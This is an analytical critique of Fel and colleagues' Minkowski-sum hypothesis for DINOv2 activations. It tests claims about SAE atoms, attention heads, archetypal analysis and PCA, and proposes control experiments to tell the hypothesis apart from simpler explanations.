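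Real probes have many weight vectors, which may all lie close to a space with only a few dimensions. The conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that the depth probe sorts distances into 256 ranges, and neighbouring ranges probably have similar weight vectors. If the 256 vectors do lie close to such a space, atoms chosen for that probe would tend to share its dimensions. This could also explain why the classification atoms are more spread out. Fel and colleagues think classification uses more atoms because its probe has a higher rank.

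A random-probe baseline would separate the task from the selection. The steps would be:

1. Replace the probe's weight vectors with random ones that have the same singular values and come from the covariance of the activations.
2. Score all 32,000 atoms with the random probe, using their real average weights.
3. Keep the top 100 and measure their cosines and eigenvalues.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with those for the real probe.

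If the atoms for the real probes were no more aligned than the atoms for random probes, the subspaces would need no further explanation. The same control would help test whether the atoms are specialised. The top 50 segmentation atoms all fire along the edges of objects, but nobody has checked how often the top 50 atoms for a random probe share an equally obvious theme.

### Atoms that fire together

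If atoms that fire together also pointed in similar directions, co-activation might explain the clusters in the dictionary. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between co-activation and dot product over all pairs of atoms. Co-activation therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in the dot products, and they conclude that it isn't the main influence on how the atoms are arranged.

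They add that some positive relation may be unavoidable in any method that reconstructs activations as a sum of atoms. Let G be the table of co-activations and C the table of dot products between atoms. Multiplying each entry of G by the matching entry of C and adding the results gives the sum of the squared lengths of all the reconstructed activations, which can't be negative.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't apply to a correlation. A correlation first subtracts each table's average, and the total also includes each atom's pairing with itself, which is always positive. Suppose atoms 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.5, and atom 3 is orthogonal to both. One token uses atoms 1 and 3, and another uses atoms 2 and 3, all with weight 1.

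| Pair of atoms | Dot product | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4, but the correlation over the three pairs is −1. Atoms that tile a curve show the same pattern. The trace argument therefore doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. A value of 0.28 could arise because tiled atoms lower the correlation while other aligned atoms raise it by responding to the same inputs, as aligned atoms usually do. Training an SAE on artificial activations with the same covariance would show what value to expect.

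### Adding up convex hulls

The hypothesis starts from a large set of landmark vectors called archetypes and divides them into groups called tiles. The convex hull of a tile contains every weighted average of its archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Fel and colleagues state two conditions:

- The set of possible activations is the Minkowski sum of the hulls, which means every vector that one can make by choosing a point from each hull and adding the points together.
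- Each activation needs only a few of the tiles.

In symbols, an activation is

x = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …) + …

where the a's are the archetypes of one active tile, the b's are those of another, and the weights inside each bracket add up to 1. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that human concepts are convex regions. If two shades are both red, for example, so is every shade on the straight path between them.

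Ordinary linear features can satisfy this definition. A feature with direction d and a strength between 0 and 3 traces a line segment from the origin to 3d, which is the convex hull of two archetypes. Activations made of many such features are sums of points from many hulls. The hypothesis therefore adds something new only if some tiles have three or more archetypes and can't be replaced by line segments.

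Fel and colleagues prove that one usually can't tell from activations alone which hulls produced a Minkowski sum. Their example is a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but also of two shorter horizontal segments and the vertical one. Similarly, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three segments, so a filled hexagon could come from two mixtures of three archetypes each or from three linear features.

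### What attention heads contribute

The main theoretical argument is that attention already works this way. An attention head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads.

Suppose one attention head has the value vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0) and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is (0.5, 0). A second head has the value vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1) and weights them equally, so its output is (0, 0.5). The layer adds the two outputs to get (0.5, 0.5). As the weights vary, the first head's outputs form a horizontal segment, the second head's form a vertical segment, and their sums fill a rectangle.

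Fel and colleagues prove that a layer's attention output always lies in the Minkowski sum of its heads' hulls, and that the possible outputs fill this sum if each head can produce any set of weights. The first result is correct but weak, because every finite set of vectors lies in some polytope. The second assumes that a head can set every token's score independently. In this version of DINOv2, each head computes its scores from a query of 64 numbers, which can't set 261 scores independently. The condition isn't necessary, so the outputs might still fill the sum, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

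There are larger gaps between this argument and a claim about whole activations:

- The value vectors come from the image, so each image has its own hulls. The hypothesis needs archetypes that stay the same across images.
- Every head contributes to every token. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect only a few active tiles.
- The residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs, which are not weighted averages of anything. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that LayerNorm isn't a linear map plus a shift either, since its scale depends on the input.
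- An untrained transformer has the same attention mechanism. If the geometry follows from attention alone, it says little about what DINOv2 learned.

Fel and colleagues also point to DINOv2's training, which compares images using two sets of 128,000 prototypes. The model computes a probability for each prototype, and they suggest that this favours activations that are mixtures of prototypes. But these probabilities measure how well an activation matches each prototype after a further network has transformed the activation. The model never builds the activation by summing the prototypes with these probabilities as weights.

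### Smooth maps and low rank within an image

Fel and colleagues motivate the Minkowski hypothesis partly with maps of single images. They ran PCA on the patches of one image at a time and showed the first three components as colours. The colours change smoothly and follow the outlines of objects, which suggested to them that patches lie between a few landmarks.

They tested whether position caused the smooth map. A linear classifier could identify a patch's exact location up to layer 8, but by the final layers the positional information had shrunk to about two dimensions, mostly around the third to fifth principal components. When they removed the positional directions from the activations of a rabbit image, the smooth map remained. This control makes it unlikely that an explicit position code explains the whole pattern.

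Removing positional information doesn't remove the resemblance between neighbouring patches. Two adjacent patches of fur look alike wherever they are in the image, and PCA turns this similarity into smooth components. Fel and colleagues argue that PCA can't create curvature because it is linear. That is true of the projection, but PCA on a random walk also gives a smooth arch. Surrogate activations that preserve the similarity between patches at each distance would show how much smoothness to expect without landmarks.

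The strongest-sounding result uses archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that fits a single convex hull. Each archetype must be a weighted average of data points, and each data point's reconstruction must be a weighted average of the archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, the method reconstructed the patches at least as accurately as the SAE. Fel and colleagues find this striking because these constraints are much stricter than an SAE's.

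However, ten archetypes can span at most nine dimensions around their mean. PCA finds the nine-dimensional flat space with the smallest squared error, so PCA with nine components must do at least as well on the same patches. The result therefore mainly shows that the patches of one image lie close to a nine-dimensional space. This may not need a special explanation, since neighbouring patches have much in common. The comparison with the SAE is also uneven, because archetypal analysis fits new archetypes to each image, whereas the SAE uses the same 32,000 atoms for all images.

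The evidence for convexity is how close the reconstruction error of archetypal analysis comes to that of PCA. For points in a plane, PCA with two components has no error. Three archetypes also reconstruct every point exactly if the points fill a triangle. If the points fill a disc, the largest triangle inside it covers only 41% of the area, and the points outside the triangle have some error. For DINOv2, the informative comparison is between the errors of archetypal analysis on an image's patches, PCA with nine components on the same patches, and archetypal analysis on random vectors with the same mean and covariance. It would be good evidence of corners if the error of archetypal analysis were close to PCA's on the real patches but much higher than PCA's on the random vectors.

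Even then, ten archetypes in one hull would support a single tile per image and not a sum of several.

### Paths between patches

Fel and colleagues also drew a straight line between two tokens' activations and measured how far points along it were from the nearest real activation. The line soon left the data. They then linked each activation to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links. This path stayed close to the data, and they interpret it as movement along the faces of polytopes.

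Almost any dataset would give this result. Both paths start and end on real activations, so their distance from the data is zero at the ends and usually rises in between. The second path stays near the data by construction, because it is a chain of short links between real activations that are nearest neighbours. This would be true whether the data formed a polytope, a sphere or a shapeless cloud.

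Taken literally, the finding would even count against the hypothesis, because a sum of convex shapes is convex. Suppose one activation is p + q and another is p′ + q′, where p and p′ lie in one convex shape and q and q′ lie in another. Their midpoint is the midpoint of p and p′ plus the midpoint of q and q′, and these two midpoints lie in the same two shapes. A straight line between two activations should therefore stay within the set of possible activations. Fel and colleagues allow different inputs to select different tiles, so the activations can form a union of several sums, and a line between two of them can leave that union. This looser version is harder to test, because a union of enough small polytopes can approximate almost any shape.

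### Blocks in one code but not the other

The definition in the conference version of Fel and colleagues' paper includes a third condition, that the table of how often archetypes occur together should contain blocks that match the tiles. The other version omits this condition from the definition but still mentions it in the text.

The SAE showed little sign of blocks. The eigenvalues of its co-activation table declined smoothly, without the gaps that a few large groups would produce. Fel and colleagues compared them with those of a random table of the same sparsity and a table with shuffled entries, and the real eigenvalues fell between the two. These baselines are imperfect because a shuffled table might be impossible for any set of codes to produce. Shuffling each atom's weights across tokens and recomputing the table would avoid this problem. Smooth eigenvalues also can't rule out thousands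 of small blocks of different sizes.

Blocks appeared in the codes from archetypal analysis after Fel and colleagues clustered the archetypes. Sorting by cluster can create blocks from noise, so the first step is to check whether the same order still gives blocks on held-out tokens. Real blocks could still have a simple cause. Rabbit patches are mixtures of a few rabbit archetypes and grass patches of a few grass archetypes, so the archetypes in each group will occur together.

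It is also unclear why a single hull should reveal the tiles. If activations are sums of points from two triangular tiles in separate planes, the combined shape has 3 × 3 = 9 corners. Archetypal analysis with enough archetypes would find these nine corners, such as "rabbit on the left" and "fox on the right". Each one is the sum of a corner from each tile, so the archetypes can't divide into one block per tile.

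A code with the correct tiles might not have bright blocks either. Suppose each tile has three archetypes, with weights spread evenly over all mixtures. The average product of two different weights is 1/12 ≈ 0.083 within a tile, where the weights must sum to one, and 1/9 ≈ 0.111 between independent tiles. If every tile is always active, as attention heads are, the blocks would be darker than their surroundings except on the diagonal. If each tile is active on 10% of tokens, independently of the others, the averages are 0.0083 and 0.0011, and the blocks are bright. The prediction therefore depends on tiles being sparsely active, which the attention argument doesn't provide.

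### What would separate the hypothesis from its rivals

Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say that several mechanisms could produce the same patterns, and decline to say that their results contradict the linear representation hypothesis. They treat the Minkowski proposal as a working hypothesis about one model.

No direct test of the Minkowski hypothesis seems to have appeared since. The closest later work is probably *Structuring Sparsity*, in which Fel and colleagues found that grouped codes describe DINOv3 activations in fewer bits than an SAE does. This supports grouping, but it doesn't test convexity, because the weights in a block can be negative and have no fixed sum. The best block size also fell as the dictionary grew, so it is harder to interpret as the size of a tile.

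A better test would compare shapes that span the same number of dimensions, so that low rank can't favour any of them. In four dimensions, these could be a single hull with five corners, the Minkowski sum of two triangles, and the Minkowski sum of four line segments. None of the three can have a lower error than PCA with four components. Each fitted shape must stay inside the convex hull of the data, because otherwise a large enough shape would contain every point. The four accounts then make different predictions.

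| What the activations are | Shape that should come closest to the PCA error |
|---|---|
| A rounded cloud | None of the three |
| Mixtures of one set of archetypes | One hull with five corners |
| Sums of two three-way mixtures | Two triangles |
| Four linear features of limited strength | Four line segments |

The Minkowski hypothesis predicts the third row. The comparison needs enough data near the corners, and it can't distinguish triangles from segments that share a plane, as in the hexagon. It should also use archetypes learned from one set of images and tested on another, because under the hypothesis, images share archetypes.

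Fel and colleagues recommend using attention weights and earlier activations, which could resolve some of the remaining ambiguity, and predict a block structure that follows the attention heads. The link to attention would be much more convincing if the tiles fitted to a layer's activations matched what individual heads add to those activations, and did so better than in an untrained network.

Steering is a weaker test of the Minkowski hypothesis than it seems. Fel and colleagues expect the effect of steering to peak at an archetype, and suggest that this could explain why pushing an activation too far along an SAE atom stops helping. But normalisation would also produce a plateau. If a vector of length 3 is added at right angles to an activation of length 1, the added direction has a strength of 0.95 after rescaling. Increasing the vector's length to 10 raises this only to 0.995, while the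 strength of the original activation falls from 0.32 to 0.10. An experiment would favour archetypes over normalisation only if the effect peaked at the predicted archetype even when every steered activation had the same length.
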